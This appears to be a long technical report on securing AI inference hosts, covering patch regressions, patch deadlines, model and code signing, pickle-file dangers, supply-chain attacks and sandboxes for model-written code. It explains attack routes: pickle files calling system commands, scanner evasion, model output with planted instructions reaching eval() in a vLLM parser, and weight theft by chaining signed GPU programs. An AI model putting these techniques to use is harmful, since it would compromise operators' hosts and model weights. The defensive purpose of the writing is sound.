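In the container program runC, a patch for one flaw brought back another that developers had already fixed. The earlier flaw, CVE-2019-19921, was a race condition, a mistake that an attacker can exploit by acting at the right moment. It affected how runC mounts volumes, which are directories that containers can share. In 2021, developers fixed CVE-2021-30465, which allowed a symbolic link, a file that points to another path, to redirect runC outside the container. According to *Bulkhead* (Fan, Li and colleagues,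 2026), this second fix changed how runC resolves paths and accidentally reintroduced the 2019 race. The race remained undetected until its disclosure in 2023 as CVE-2023-27561.

An operator who installed both updates promptly would therefore have been vulnerable to the old attack again for nearly two years. Developers usually guard against this with regression tests, which repeat old attacks on each new version. Race conditions are hard to test for, though, because the attack may work only with particular timing.

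A fix can also be incomplete. vLLM has an optional feature that accepts prompts as tables of numbers instead of text, and malformed tables could corrupt its memory. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-56340* (2026), the original fix for this flaw, CVE-2025-62164, turned the feature off by default but didn't address the cause. The security tracker of NixOS, a Linux distribution, lists a later flaw that let malformed data past the existing check when the feature was on, which vLLM fixed in version 0.26.0.

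llama.cpp's RPC server has a similar history. Its developers fixed a missing memory check in build b8492, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-34159 Detail*. Intruder's *CVE-2026-78147* (2026) describes a separate flaw in the same function and notes that the earlier fix had not added checks for the fields involved. Someone reported it to the project, but the project's system closed the report automatically because of inactivity.

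Fan and colleagues' system, Bulkhead, tries to prevent such mistakes. A language model drafts a patch, and a separate program called a model checker searches a simplified description of the patch for any order of events that breaks the container's isolation or blocks a legitimate file. If the checker finds one, the language model uses it to revise the patch. The result is only as good as the description and the rules in it, so maintainers still have to review the code.

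### How fast attackers and deadlines are

Fan and colleagues also ran Bulkhead on 82 container-related projects and found 20 previously unknown vulnerabilities in 18 of them. They counted a flaw only after a test attack had worked in an isolated environment. They compare the 20 with 47 publicly reported flaws of the same kind over the past decade, though only three of the 20 had CVE numbers at the time of writing. The project maintainers acknowledged the findings. The comparison indicates how quickly AI can add to the patching workload, but it covers only one type of flaw.

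Estimates of how quickly attackers exploit a flaw depend on the date from which the time is measured. VulnCheck recorded 884 flaws that were first known to be exploited in 2025, and attackers began exploiting about 29 percent of them on or before the day the CVE was published. Mandiant, Google's security company, measured from the release of the patch. Of 41 flaws disclosed in 2023 that attackers first exploited after a patch was available, they exploited 5 within a day, 12 within a week and 23 within a month. Both counts include only flaws with known exploitation, so neither measures the risk that an average CVE will be exploited. The Mandiant figures also predate the recent growth in AI-assisted searching for flaws.

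Official deadlines also start at different points. CISA's 2021 directive gave federal civilian agencies two weeks by default to fix recent flaws in its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, and let CISA set shorter deadlines for grave risks. The British certification scheme Cyber Essentials allows 14 days from the release of an update if the flaw is critical or high-risk, or if the vendor doesn't state its severity.

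Under Cyber Essentials, the deadline for patching the llama.cpp flaw would have been December 8, two weeks after the fix. CISA's rule set no deadline as of November 27, because the flaw was still absent from the catalogue. Starting the deadline only after known exploitation keeps the workload small but does not protect the first victims.

### Should operators patch at once?

One reason to patch at once is that a fix reveals the flaw. Anyone can compare the old and new code of an open-source program, and the vLLM project even explained in its notes what the fix was for. Fan and colleagues' system produced working attacks for flaws that nobody had reported, and building one from a published fix should be easier.

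The argument also depends on attackers using this information before the operator would otherwise patch. Attackers exploit only a small share of CVEs, but operators can't reliably predict which ones, and the Mandiant figures suggest that a month is often too long to leave those unpatched.

Attackers must also be able to reach the flaw. Most llama.cpp installations don't run the RPC server, so attackers often can't reach its RPC flaw. They can more often reach vLLM's image flaw, because a public service that accepts images has to process files from strangers. The update must also remove the flaw without adding a worse one. Updates can fail to do this, as with runC, but one regression is weak evidence against updating in general, since staying on an old version keeps all of its publicly known flaws.

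Finally, fast patching is justified only if waiting does more harm than a faulty update. Opponents of fast patching have good evidence here. When vLLM released 0.20.0 in May, one fault broke the model gpt-oss on some multi-GPU machines and another sharply slowed DeepSeek V4. Luu reports that the team had to issue two emergency patches within days. The team has since added nightly tests of speed and accuracy on 17 combinations of models and hardware.

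Installing the security fix in vLLM 0.25.0 carried risks because it came with 558 code changes, a new default method of running many models, and the removal of support for others, including Grok. By July 14, vLLM had issued 0.25.1 because the new release could fail to start a model on hosts without FFmpeg, a common video program. An operator who updated every host on the first day might therefore have taken the whole service down, which was also the most that an attacker could have done by exploiting the flaw.

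This is a good reason to test on a few hosts first, but it doesn't justify waiting a month. In the meantime, the operator can use a mitigation. For the image flaw, Ferris suggests requiring a login for the API and restricting who can send images.

Fast updates may also bring in malicious releases, as the attack on LiteLLM showed. The malicious LiteLLM release was online for about two hours, so a rule to wait one day before installing anything new would have avoided it. A one-day wait fits within a three-day deadline. Catching a malicious release that stays undetected for longer requires checks on the release itself. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, the operator may have to skip the wait and have someone examine the update instead.

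A simple calculation shows what a shorter deadline gains. Suppose the company with 100 hosts updates them at a steady rate and finishes exactly on the deadline. On average, half the hosts are still vulnerable during that period:

3-day deadline: 100 × 3 ÷ 2 = 150 exposed machine-days

30-day deadline: 100 × 30 ÷ 2 = 1,500 exposed machine-days

The benefit depends on when attacks begin. The table counts only the days on which a host is vulnerable and attacks are under way.

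| Attacks begin | 3-day deadline | 30-day deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days before the patch is available | 1,150 machine-days | 2,500 machine-days |
| On the day of the patch | 150 | 1,500 |
| 5 days after the patch | 0 | About 1,040 |
| 30 days after the patch, or never | 0 | 0 |

If attackers had a head start, the shorter deadline reduces exposure by only about half, and the company also has to look for signs of an earlier break-in. Machine-days can understate the danger of a single forgotten host, because under either deadline one vulnerable machine may be enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

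The shorter deadline needs more spare capacity. If each host is out of service for two hours, updating all 100 takes 200 host-hours. Spread evenly over three days and nights, the updates keep just under three hosts out of service at any time. Over 30 days, they keep one host out of service for about a quarter of the time. If staff work only eight hours a day, meeting the three-day deadline means taking more than eight hosts out of service at once. The company could reserve three-day updates for flaws that strangers can reach, and install other fixes with its regular releases.

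## Signed software and the approval of code before it runs

A patch helps only if the file that reaches the host is the one its developers meant to publish. Operators check this with hashes, digital signatures and provenance records, and they use allow lists to decide which programs may run. Products often combine these four tools, but each serves a different purpose.

### What each tool proves

A hash is a short number that a program computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method produces a 256-bit hash from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match proves that a file is identical to the one hashed earlier. The match doesn't show who computed the earlier hash, and an attacker who replaces a file on a download page can usually replace the hash beside it too.

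To create a digital signature, the publisher hashes the file and combines the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't produce one. A valid signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file. Since anyone can create a key pair, the check means little unless the operator has decided in advance whose key to accept.

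A provenance record is a signed statement of how a file was made, such as which build system produced it from which version of the source code. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates such claims from integrity claims, which give a model's hash, and from claims about a model's properties, such as a test score. The signature proves who made a claim but not that it is true, so if the claim turns out to be false, users know which signer to stop trusting.

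An allow list specifies which programs may run on a host, and the host blocks all others. The list records the operator's decisions but doesn't prove anything about the programs. An entry can specify a hash, which allows only one version of one file, or a signer, which allows everything the signer publishes, including future releases.

### From power-on to the first prompt

Secure boot begins a chain in which each program checks the next one before running it. The machine's firmware holds a list of keys it accepts and a list of signatures and programs it must reject. The table shows the chain on a typical Linux host that runs containers under Kubernetes.

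| Link | Who signs | Who verifies | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot loader | Microsoft signs the small first loader that most Linux distributions use | The firmware, if secure boot is on | The firmware refuses to run the loader |
| Kernel | The Linux distribution | The boot loader | The host doesn't start |
| GPU driver module | The distribution, or the operator with a key of their own | The kernel | The host starts without working GPUs |
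| Container image | The publisher or the operator, if either chooses to | An extra program in Kubernetes that the operator has to install | Kubernetes refuses to create the container |
| Inference engine | Usually whoever signs the image that contains it | Python's installer can compare hashes if the operator lists them | The installation stops |
| Model file | Some publishers | A separate tool that the operator has to run | The tool reports an error, and the operator has to keep the engine from loading the file |

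The first three checks run automatically on the major distributions once secure boot is on. They also remove root's usual ability to load new code into the kernel. With secure boot off, most distributions' kernels load unsigned modules and only record the event.

The GPU driver is a weak point in code signing. Many hosts build the driver's module themselves for each new kernel and sign it with a private key, which is often stored on the same disk. An attacker with root access can then use that key to sign a malicious module, which the kernel will accept. Operators can avoid this by using a module that the distribution has already signed, or by building and signing the module on a separate machine.

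A container image tag such as `latest` can point to different images over time, so an operator should specify the image's digest, a hash of its contents. The container runtime then rejects a download that doesn't match the digest, though the digest alone doesn't show who made the image.

All these checks take place when a program starts or loads, so they can't detect an attacker who later exploits a flaw in the running engine, as Shi and colleagues did with vLLM. Remote attestation, in which hardware signs a report of what a host has started, lets a remote party confirm that the checks took place.

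### Why a model file needs its own rule

A model file in Python's pickle format can run code as it loads, unlike the ordinary data files that administrators usually worry about less than programs. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pickle file as a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. One instruction imports a function by name and another calls it. In the simplest attack, the file imports `posix.system`, which runs operating-system commands, and calls it with the attacker's command. That command runs with all the engine's permissions. The vLLM flaw that Shi and colleagues used was of this kind, since older versions didn't restrict what a pickle file could import.

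A safetensors file consists of a header that describes each block of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves. It contains no instructions. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, the format limits the header to 100 megabytes so that a malformed file can't exhaust the host's memory. GGUF, the format that llama.cpp uses, also holds only data.

Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on the company's hub, the largest public collection of models. Pickle is still in use there, however. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 popular repositories created on the hub between July 2025 and June 2026 and found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of them (9.3 percent). The publishers included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *PickleBall* (2025) reports that publishers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the old pickle file beside the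 new one. In its automatic mode, vLLM falls back on PyTorch's older, pickle-based format when it finds no safetensors file. An operator should therefore set the engine to accept only safetensors.

Someone who must use a pickle file has two partial defenses. A restricted loader runs only approved instructions, but it also rejects some harmless models. In one test that Qin and colleagues cite, the PickleBall loader failed on 51 of 252 harmless models. A scanner examines the file without loading it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, flagged 177 of 706 harmless models. Scanners can also miss attacks. Qin and colleagues built files that alter a table Python uses to look up functions by number, so that an innocent-looking number leads to a dangerous function. The scanner ModelScan missed all of them.

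The scanner DITTO follows each instruction in a file without executing the dangerous ones, then judges what the file is meant to do. It caught all 92 malicious models in its test set and wrongly flagged 0.7 percent of the 959 harmless ones. Its false-alarm rate, which is lower than PickleScan's, matters because malicious files are rare. If 10 files in 10,000 were malicious, reviewers would face about 2,500 false alarms with PickleScan and about 70 with DITTO. But DITTO's developers chose the attacks in the test set, and an attacker who knows how the scanner works may find others that it misses.

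A data-only format is the stronger protection because it removes the instructions instead of trying to judge them. It covers only the weights file, however. A model's directory can also contain Python code, which vLLM runs only if the operator allows it, and a chat template, which determines how the engine arranges a conversation before the model processes it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates that succeeds when the publisher has signed only the weights. A rule for model files could therefore read:

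> The engine shall load weights only from data-only formats, and only after every file in the model's directory has matched a manifest signed by a publisher on the approved list.

Even this rule can't reveal harmful behavior that someone has trained into the weights. The numbers would be exactly those that the publisher released.

### How model signing works

The manifest in that rule is the central idea of OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format from the Open Source Security Foundation. As Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain, it treats a model as a bundle of files:

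1. The publisher's tool hashes every file in the bundle, including weights, configuration and tokenizer, and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The tool signs the manifest and saves the signature in a separate file, so the model itself doesn't change.
3. The user's tool checks the signature and whether it comes from the expected publisher.
4. It then hashes the files on the user's disk and compares them with the manifest. One mismatch is enough to fail the whole model.

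CoSAI recommends running this check right after the download and again just before the engine loads the model, since someone could alter the files in between. Hashing hundreds of gigabytes takes time, but the tool can work on many files at once.

Publishers can sign with a conventional long-lived key or with Sigstore, a free signing service. *Sentry* (2025) explains that Sigstore ties a signature to an online account and records it in a public log. The signer logs in and receives a certificate that expires after about ten minutes, and so has no long-lived key to guard. The log lets publishers look for signatures in their name that they didn't make.

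Some large publishers have adopted OMS. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. IBM's *Granite trust, safety and security* gives users a command that accepts a Granite model only if a named IBM account signed it. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, reports that Google's model hub Kaggle is adopting OMS.

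Users seem to be further behind. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* notes that NIM, the company's packaged inference software, compares checksums automatically, but users have to verify the signature themselves. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) found that public code referred to 3,757 of the 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as dangerous. They then looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used such models, and none of the patterns included a check of where the model came from. A rare check might not show up as a pattern, and developers who choose flagged models may be less careful than most, but the result suggests that verification is far from routine.

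A signature can also cover a different file from the one that runs. Many people run quantized models, which store each number in fewer bits and are often made by someone other than the original developer. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, point out that the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover the quantized copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove that the copy is faithful to the original.

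To prove that a quantized file came from a signed original, someone has to repeat the quantization and get exactly the same bytes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most popular GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, and none recorded enough about the build environment to allow this. The obstacle is mostly missing documentation. After supplying a compiler setting and, where needed, the exact recipe for each block of weights, they reproduced seven of eight files from four repositories. An operator who holds the signed original can avoid the problem by quantizing it in-house and signing the result.

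### Deny-all execution in the SL5 draft

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has the strictest rules for the machines nearest the weights. It allows only tested and signed code to run in a Weight Enclave. This rule falls under CM-7(5), which blocks every program that isn't on an approved list. NIST's discussion of CM-7(5) allows lists as detailed as individual scripts, drivers and kernel functions. The draft also bans interactive coding, which closes a gap in such lists, because someone who can type commands into a Python session can run code that nobody has approved.

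The draft's version of SI-7(15) extends code signing to the AI chips. NIST's text requires authentication before installation, but the draft requires the chip to verify all code before running it, including the small programs that carry out a model's individual operations. This also catches files altered after installation. A related entry requires the chips to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker fully controls the host.

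Signed programs can still be harmful when combined. One approved program might copy a block of memory and another might send results to the host, and an attacker who controlled the order in which they ran could use them to extract the model's weights. Thiergart and colleagues propose that the chip's firmware accept only approved sequences of operations, or that engineers merge many operations into larger programs and verify that these don't leak data. They acknowledge that current commercial chips lack a mechanism to prevent such combinations.

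These rules would slow research down. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, need direct access to the weights, so they would have to get each new experiment tested and signed before running it in the enclave. The draft's rules are looser for research that doesn't need such access. In the wider SL5 Network, people and models may run code that hasn't passed full human review, as long as it stays in a separate physical or virtual machine with limited privileges. Code outside these machines is still subject to allow-list principles, which the organization can balance against the speed of development.

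### Malicious releases with valid signatures

Treating validly signed software as safe assumes that the signer meant to release this code, that the code is harmless, that nobody else can use the signer's key, and that the signature covers everything that runs. These assumptions can fail through honest mistakes, since a signature would have been just as valid on the vLLM versions with known flaws. Attacks in 2026 tested them further.

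In six minutes on May 11, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a popular set of tools for building web applications. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarizes the project's account. One of TanStack's automated workflows ran code from outsiders' proposed changes and gave it access to the project's build cache. The attackers used this workflow to plant files in the cache, which a later build picked up. Their code then took a publishing token from the build machine's memory.

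TanStack's own build system produced the malicious packages, so they carried genuine provenance records. The records met Build Level 3 of SLSA, a scale for the security of software builds. At that level, a build's own steps should have no access to the key that signs the record. CERT.UG, Uganda's national computer emergency team, called these the first malicious packages with valid Level 3 records on npm, the main JavaScript registry.

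The same campaign reached AI software within hours. Tom's Hardware reported malicious versions of the official JavaScript packages from Mistral AI, a French model developer. CERT.UG also listed Python packages from Mistral and Guardrails AI, which makes filters for language models. It is unclear whether these packages also had valid provenance.

Provenance still helped narrow the investigation by pointing to the build system. But to keep such a release off a host, an operator needs a list of approved hashes instead of approved signers. An attack on LiteLLM seven months earlier, in March 2026, illustrates the difference. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update*, two malicious versions were on Python's public package index for about 40 minutes. The company believes the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner it used in its build process. Customers who ran the official container image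 were unaffected, because its build uses fixed versions of its dependencies and didn't pick up the new releases.

An operator who uses a fixed list of approved hashes will eventually have to approve a newer version, ideally after the waiting period described earlier. If staff approve every new hash without reviewing it, the list offers no more protection than trusting the signer.

### Stolen signing keys

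The TanStack malware also infected the devices of two OpenAI employees who had access to code repositories containing signing certificates for the company's iOS, macOS and Windows apps. A thief could have used the certificates to sign a fake ChatGPT app as OpenAI's. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone did this.

Revoking the certificates at once could have blocked OpenAI's genuine apps. The company announced the incident on May 13 and scheduled the revocation of its macOS certificate for June 12 to give users time to update. In the meantime, it relied on a second check called notarization, the approval Apple issues after scanning a Mac app, and worked to block new notarizations under the old certificate. A fake app would have had a valid signature but no notarization, so macOS would have blocked it unless the user overrode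 the warning.

A Linux inference host usually has no such second check. It will accept files signed with a stolen key until an administrator removes that key from its trusted list, so the operator needs to know which hosts trust which keys and should practice replacing a key. Publishers can reduce the risk by keeping private keys in a hardware device that signs files but never releases the keys. Malware can still use the device to sign files, but only while it has access to the device.

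Sigstore's short-lived certificates, like the short-lived credentials described earlier, do not stop an attacker who acts before they expire. The TanStack attackers needed only six minutes, and they acted from inside the build while its credentials were valid.

OpenAI had begun to introduce a minimum age for new packages, but the two devices hadn't received the setting yet. The company says the updated configuration would have prevented the download.

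### Code that nobody has signed

Some code doesn't exist until shortly before it runs, so nobody could have signed it in advance. An allow list that approves the Python interpreter also indirectly approves every script the interpreter can open. Linux has tools that also check script files, but they miss commands typed directly or assembled in memory. On an inference host, where the set of scripts rarely changes, an operator can keep all Python files in a signed, read-only image and prevent the engine's account from starting new programs. Like removing the shell, these measures don't stop an attacker who already controls the engine.

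Inference engines also generate GPU programs, called kernels, at run time. vLLM uses PyTorch's compiler and Triton to produce kernels suited to the model and GPU, then saves them in a directory on disk so that the next start is faster. The engine's account must be able to write to that directory. An attacker who gains control of the engine can therefore leave altered kernels there, and the engine may load them after a restart even if the operator has fixed the original flaw.

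The operator can instead generate the GPU programs on a separate build machine, test and sign them, and give the engine a read-only copy. This is less flexible, because a new model or type of GPU will need another build first. Downloading finished GPU programs would be easier, but CoSAI's *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025) warns that pre-compiled binaries for such hardware may contain compromised code. Under the SL5 draft's version of SI-7(15), a chip would not run any GPU program that the engine had just generated, unless the compiler could also sign it. A compiler that could sign programs would need as much protection as a signing key.

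Neither signing nor human approval works for an agent that writes a new script for every task. A program could sign each script automatically, but the signature would prove only that the agent wrote it. People can review a few important scripts, but not thousands a day. The remaining option is to let the code run unsigned where it can do little damage. The SL5 draft takes this approach for experiments that models design.

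## Sandboxes that protect the host from the code it runs

A sandbox limits what the code inside it can do to the host, but it doesn't protect that code from the host. An administrator can still read a sandboxed script, its memory and its results, even though the script can't read the administrator's files. Trusted execution environments provide the opposite protection by keeping the code's data from the host.

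A sandbox restricts a program more than account-based access control does. A program normally receives all the permissions of the account that starts it, so a script run by a developer's coding agent can open the developer's SSH keys. A sandbox takes that permission away from the script while the developer keeps it.

A plain container is mainly a way to package a program with the libraries it needs. It also restricts what the program can see of the machine, which gives the host some protection, but how much depends on the container's settings. For example, Docker's `--privileged` option gives a container all of root's capabilities and access to the host's devices, so the container barely protects the host.

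### Mechanisms from weakest to strongest

Linux builds containers from namespaces and control groups (cgroups). A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of something that the whole machine would otherwise share. *A Measurement Study on Linux Container Security* (Lin, Lei and colleagues) lists seven kinds, including one for the file tree and one for network addresses and ports. Cgroups limit how much memory, processor time and other resources the group can use. Neither mechanism stops code in the container from making system calls to the host's kernel, so a flaw in how the kernel handles any of those calls may let the code escape.

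A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs before each system call to decide whether to allow it. The filter can check the call's number and numerical arguments, but not data in memory that an argument points to. It can therefore stop a program from opening any files, but it can't allow one path and refuse another. Docker's default filter permitted more than 300 system calls when Lin and colleagues examined it. They warn that giving a container many capabilities can undo a strict filter.

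Landlock, a newer part of the kernel, lets a process without root privileges limit itself, and every process it later starts, to certain directories and network ports. The process can add further limits but can't lift any. However, namespaces, seccomp and Landlock all rely on the host's kernel to enforce their rules, so one serious kernel flaw can defeat all three.

gVisor, which Google developed, places another program between the container and the host's kernel. *Securing Operating Systems Through Fine-grained Kernel Access Limitation for IoT Systems* (2025) describes its two parts. The Sentry acts as a kernel for the container and handles most system calls itself, while the Gofer passes requests for files to the host. An attacker normally has to take over the Sentry first and then find a flaw in the smaller set of host calls that the Sentry can make. The paper ranks gVisor below virtual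 machines because the host's kernel still handles some calls.

Kata Containers runs each container in a lightweight virtual machine with its own kernel. Firecracker creates small virtual machines and simulates only a few devices for them, which leaves less code for an attacker to exploit. Code that takes over the guest kernel can still attack those simulated devices and KVM, the hypervisor in the host's kernel.

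In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) measured the overhead of some of this protection. Sandlock is a tool that combines Landlock and seccomp with a supervisor process, which makes the decisions that depend on what a program is doing. *Caging the Agents* (2026) gives figures for gVisor on Kubernetes, and *Tracekit Box* (2026) describes a Firecracker sandbox for agents.

| Mechanism | What code inside can still reach | Overhead |
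|---|---|---|
| Namespaces and cgroups | Every system call of the host's kernel | Docker, which adds a seccomp filter, took about 260 ms to run a trivial command and reached 76% of normal throughput on the database Redis |
| Seccomp | The calls that the filter allows | With Landlock, in Sandlock: about 5 ms to start and no measurable loss of throughput on Redis |
| Landlock | The listed files and ports, and kernel functions that Landlock doesn't cover | Same test as seccomp |
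| gVisor | The Sentry, and the host calls that the Sentry makes | About 200 ms to start; 2 to 5 ms for each new TCP connection; 20 to 40% on sequential file reads |
| Firecracker | The guest kernel, a few simulated devices and KVM | From about 100 ms to the low hundreds of ms to start |

These figures come from different machines, so they allow only a rough comparison. Wang and Zheng tested their own tool, Sandlock, against Docker on one modest workstation. They list start-up times for gVisor and Firecracker but don't describe a test of either. Sandlock becomes slower when its supervisor has to check every network message. A short exchange then took 55 microseconds instead of 20, though this hardly matters to an agent that waits seconds for a model's answer.

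Start-up time matters more. An agent that ran 30 short commands a minute, each in a new sandbox, would spend about 0.2 seconds of that minute waiting for Sandlock to start, or about 8 seconds waiting for Docker. The operator could avoid the wait by keeping one container open for the whole task, but then a malicious command could leave files or background processes that affect later commands.

Security is harder to measure than speed. *ClawLess* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts 37 CVEs for Docker in ten years, five of them scored above 9.0, and only one for gVisor. Part of the difference is probably due to Docker being much more widely used and therefore more closely scrutinized. But Docker's count leaves out flaws in the Linux kernel, which can also let code escape from a container.

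### A sandbox for code that a model writes

On an execution host, the same limits help whether harmful code comes from a model's mistake, a prompt injection or a malicious package. A requirement might read:

> The execution host shall run all model-written code in a sandbox. The code shall read only system libraries and the files of its task, write only to a temporary copy of those files, and connect only to services on an approved list. It shall use at most 4 gigabytes of memory and 100 processes. After 10 minutes, the host shall stop every process in the sandbox.

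The numbers are examples, and a task that compiles a large program would need higher ones.

| Limit | How the host can enforce it | Test from inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Landlock rules, or a container with read-only directories | Try to read an SSH key and to write outside the task's directory |
| Network | No direct connection, only a proxy that holds the approved list | Try to reach an unlisted server |
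| Time | A timer outside the sandbox that ends the whole cgroup | Start a background process and check that it stops too |
| Memory and processes | Cgroup limits | Try to exceed each limit |

Each attempt should fail, and the task's normal work should succeed. Wang and Zheng ran ten such checks on Sandlock, and all gave the expected result. The checks confirm that the rules are active, which nobody had confirmed in Anthropic's misconfigured test environments. However, none of the checks tried to exploit the kernel.

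Writing to a temporary copy protects the original files from a mistaken command. Sandlock can show a list of the changes and then either apply or discard them. The list only helps if someone reads it, and discarding the changes can't take back anything the program has already sent over the network.

The network limit is the hardest to get right. A list of approved addresses isn't precise enough, because many websites and customers can share one address. For example, an approved AI service may also accept data sent with an attacker's account. A proxy can instead check the website, path and type of each request. Most traffic is encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt it, which works only if programs in the sandbox trust its certificate.

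The proxy can also keep passwords and keys out of the sandbox, as in Anthropic's agent design described earlier. In *Tracekit Box*, the virtual machine contains only a placeholder for each key. The proxy on the host replaces the placeholder with the real key in requests to specified servers, and removes the key from any reply that contains it.

A program that can read private data and also send messages can leak the data through an approved service. One remedy is to split the task between two programs. In Sandlock, the first might read customer records without network access and pass a summary to the second, which can use the network but can't open the records. The kernel enforces this separation but doesn't check the summary, so an attacker who controls the first program can put the records into it.

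ClawLess, the system that Lu and colleagues designed, changes the agent's permissions during the task. One of its rules is:

Read ∈ P(file, Agent, t) ⇒ □ ¬ Write ∈ P(socket, Agent)

P stands for the agent's permissions, t for a point in time and □ for "from now on". The agent may send data through a network socket only until it reads a sensitive file. The rule prevents direct leaks without relying on the model's good behavior, but it rules out useful work, such as reading a customer's record and then emailing that customer. Lu and colleagues report no tests of how well ClawLess works in practice.

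Time and memory limits mostly prevent waste and outages. Sandlock's memory limit counts the address space that a program requests, and many harmless programs request far more than they use. Cgroups instead count the memory in use, and Wang and Zheng recommend them for defending against programs that deliberately try to exhaust the machine's resources.

### Model output as untrusted input to the engine

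An inference engine isn't supposed to run code that a model writes, but a flaw in vLLM allowed this. To use a tool, a model generates text containing the tool's name and parameters, which a parser in the engine turns into a structured request for the harness. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the parser for Qwen3-Coder, a programming model, passed some parameters to Python's `eval()` function, which runs text as code. A user who got the model to put code in those parameters could therefore run commands on the inference host.

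The flaw, CVE-2025-9141, has a severity score of 8.8. CIRCL's *GHSA-79j6-g2m3-jgfw* explains that it affected only servers where the operator had turned on tool calling and selected this parser. On those servers, it affected only parameters whose type the parser didn't recognize. vLLM introduced the flaw in version 0.10.0 and fixed it in 0.10.1.1.

Few servers may have met these conditions, but the mistake is worth studying because the dangerous text came from the model. A firewall that looked for code in users' requests could have missed it, since a user can ask the model for text without writing it out. The user might also be innocent, if a document they gave the model contained planted instructions. Developers therefore have to treat model output as untrusted input. A parser should read a parameter as a number, a list or text and reject everything else.

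A sandbox can limit the damage if a parser fails anyway. vLLM's API server, which parses tool calls, is a separate process from the workers that hold the model. It has to accept network connections but doesn't need the GPU or the weights. After starting the other processes, it could use Landlock to give up access to the weights file and to all but a few directories. Landlock also prevents a restricted process from reading the memory of a less restricted one. This matters because the workers normally run under the same account as the server. An attacker in the API server could still read prompts and send malformed messages to the engine core, so this protects the weights better than it protects users' data.

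### Why GPU access weakens the boundary

The workers can't give up as much access. Each one has to send commands to NVIDIA's driver in the host's kernel, so a seccomp filter must permit ioctl calls. The filter can check each command's number, but not the data that comes with it. gVisor can refuse commands it doesn't recognize, but it has to forward the others to the same driver, because only the driver can operate the GPU. Code in either kind of sandbox may therefore be able to reach a flaw in the driver.

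Privileged programs must also cross the container boundary during startup. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which includes the runtime hook described earlier, adds GPU files and libraries to each new container. Its hooks run as root on the host and handle files from the container's image. Wiz notes that some of the container's restrictions aren't yet in force then. A bug in a hook may let a malicious image gain access to the host before any code in the container has started, so a strict seccomp filter on that code won't help.

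This happened with CVE-2024-0132, which has a severity score of 9.0. The toolkit checked a file path in the container and used it later, when the path could already point somewhere else. A malicious image could exploit the delay to gain access to the host's files and then to the whole host. Wiz found several cloud providers where the flaw was exploitable, and in some cases an attacker could have taken over a Kubernetes cluster that many customers shared. The flaw also affected gVisor, because it relied on the toolkit to set up its containers.

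NVIDIA released a fix in September 2024, but it was incomplete. The remaining flaw received its own number, CVE-2025-23359, and a severity score of 8.3. GCVE (2025) lists all versions up to 1.17.3 as vulnerable. In version 1.17.4, NVIDIA stopped the toolkit from adding certain libraries from the container's own files to the default library path. Some applications needed the old behavior, so NVIDIA included an option, `allow-cuda-compat-libs-from-container`, that restores it and removes the protection. According to The Hacker News (2025), the security company Trend Micro reported in April 2025 that version 1.17.4 was still exposed with this option on. An auditor would therefore miss the exposure by checking only the version number and not the option.

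A separate flaw in the toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, also has a score of 9.0. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* traces it to a hook that inherited environment variables from the container's image. Whoever made the image could use these variables to influence a program running as root outside the container and take over the host. Wiz reported the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on May 17, 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin 59 days later.

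Version 1.17.8 of the toolkit fixes the flaw, as does version 25.3.1 of the GPU Operator, which installs the toolkit on Kubernetes hosts. Operators who couldn't update could turn off the affected hook. According to The Hacker News, Wiz estimated that the flaw affected 37 percent of cloud environments. The risk depended on who could start a container. A cloud provider that ran customers' images on shared machines was in serious danger, but a company that ran only its own signed images was much safer, even if its servers were open to the internet.

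### The same weakness in other container tools

NVIDIA's first flaw was a path traversal, in which a privileged program follows a path that leads outside the directory it should stay in. The 20 new flaws that Bulkhead, the AI system described earlier, found in container software were also path traversals.

Fan and colleagues explain that these flaws recur because the kernel handles a container's files and the host's files with the same mechanisms, even though the container has its own view of the file tree. When a privileged program on the host opens a path inside a container, the kernel can't determine whether the resulting file belongs to the container or the host, so each tool has to check this itself. Researchers have proposed moving the check into the kernel, but Linux's maintainers have not accepted the design, which would require extensive changes and might block legitimate operations.

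Bulkhead identified 271 functions in which the host handles a container's files and flagged 35 of them as suspicious. The table shows how many it confirmed in each type of project.

| Type of project | Repositories | Functions examined | Flagged | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container management tools | 38 | 130 | 10 | 8 |
| Toolkits and build tools | 31 | 122 | 18 | 11 |
| AI sandboxes | 13 | 19 | 7 | 1 |

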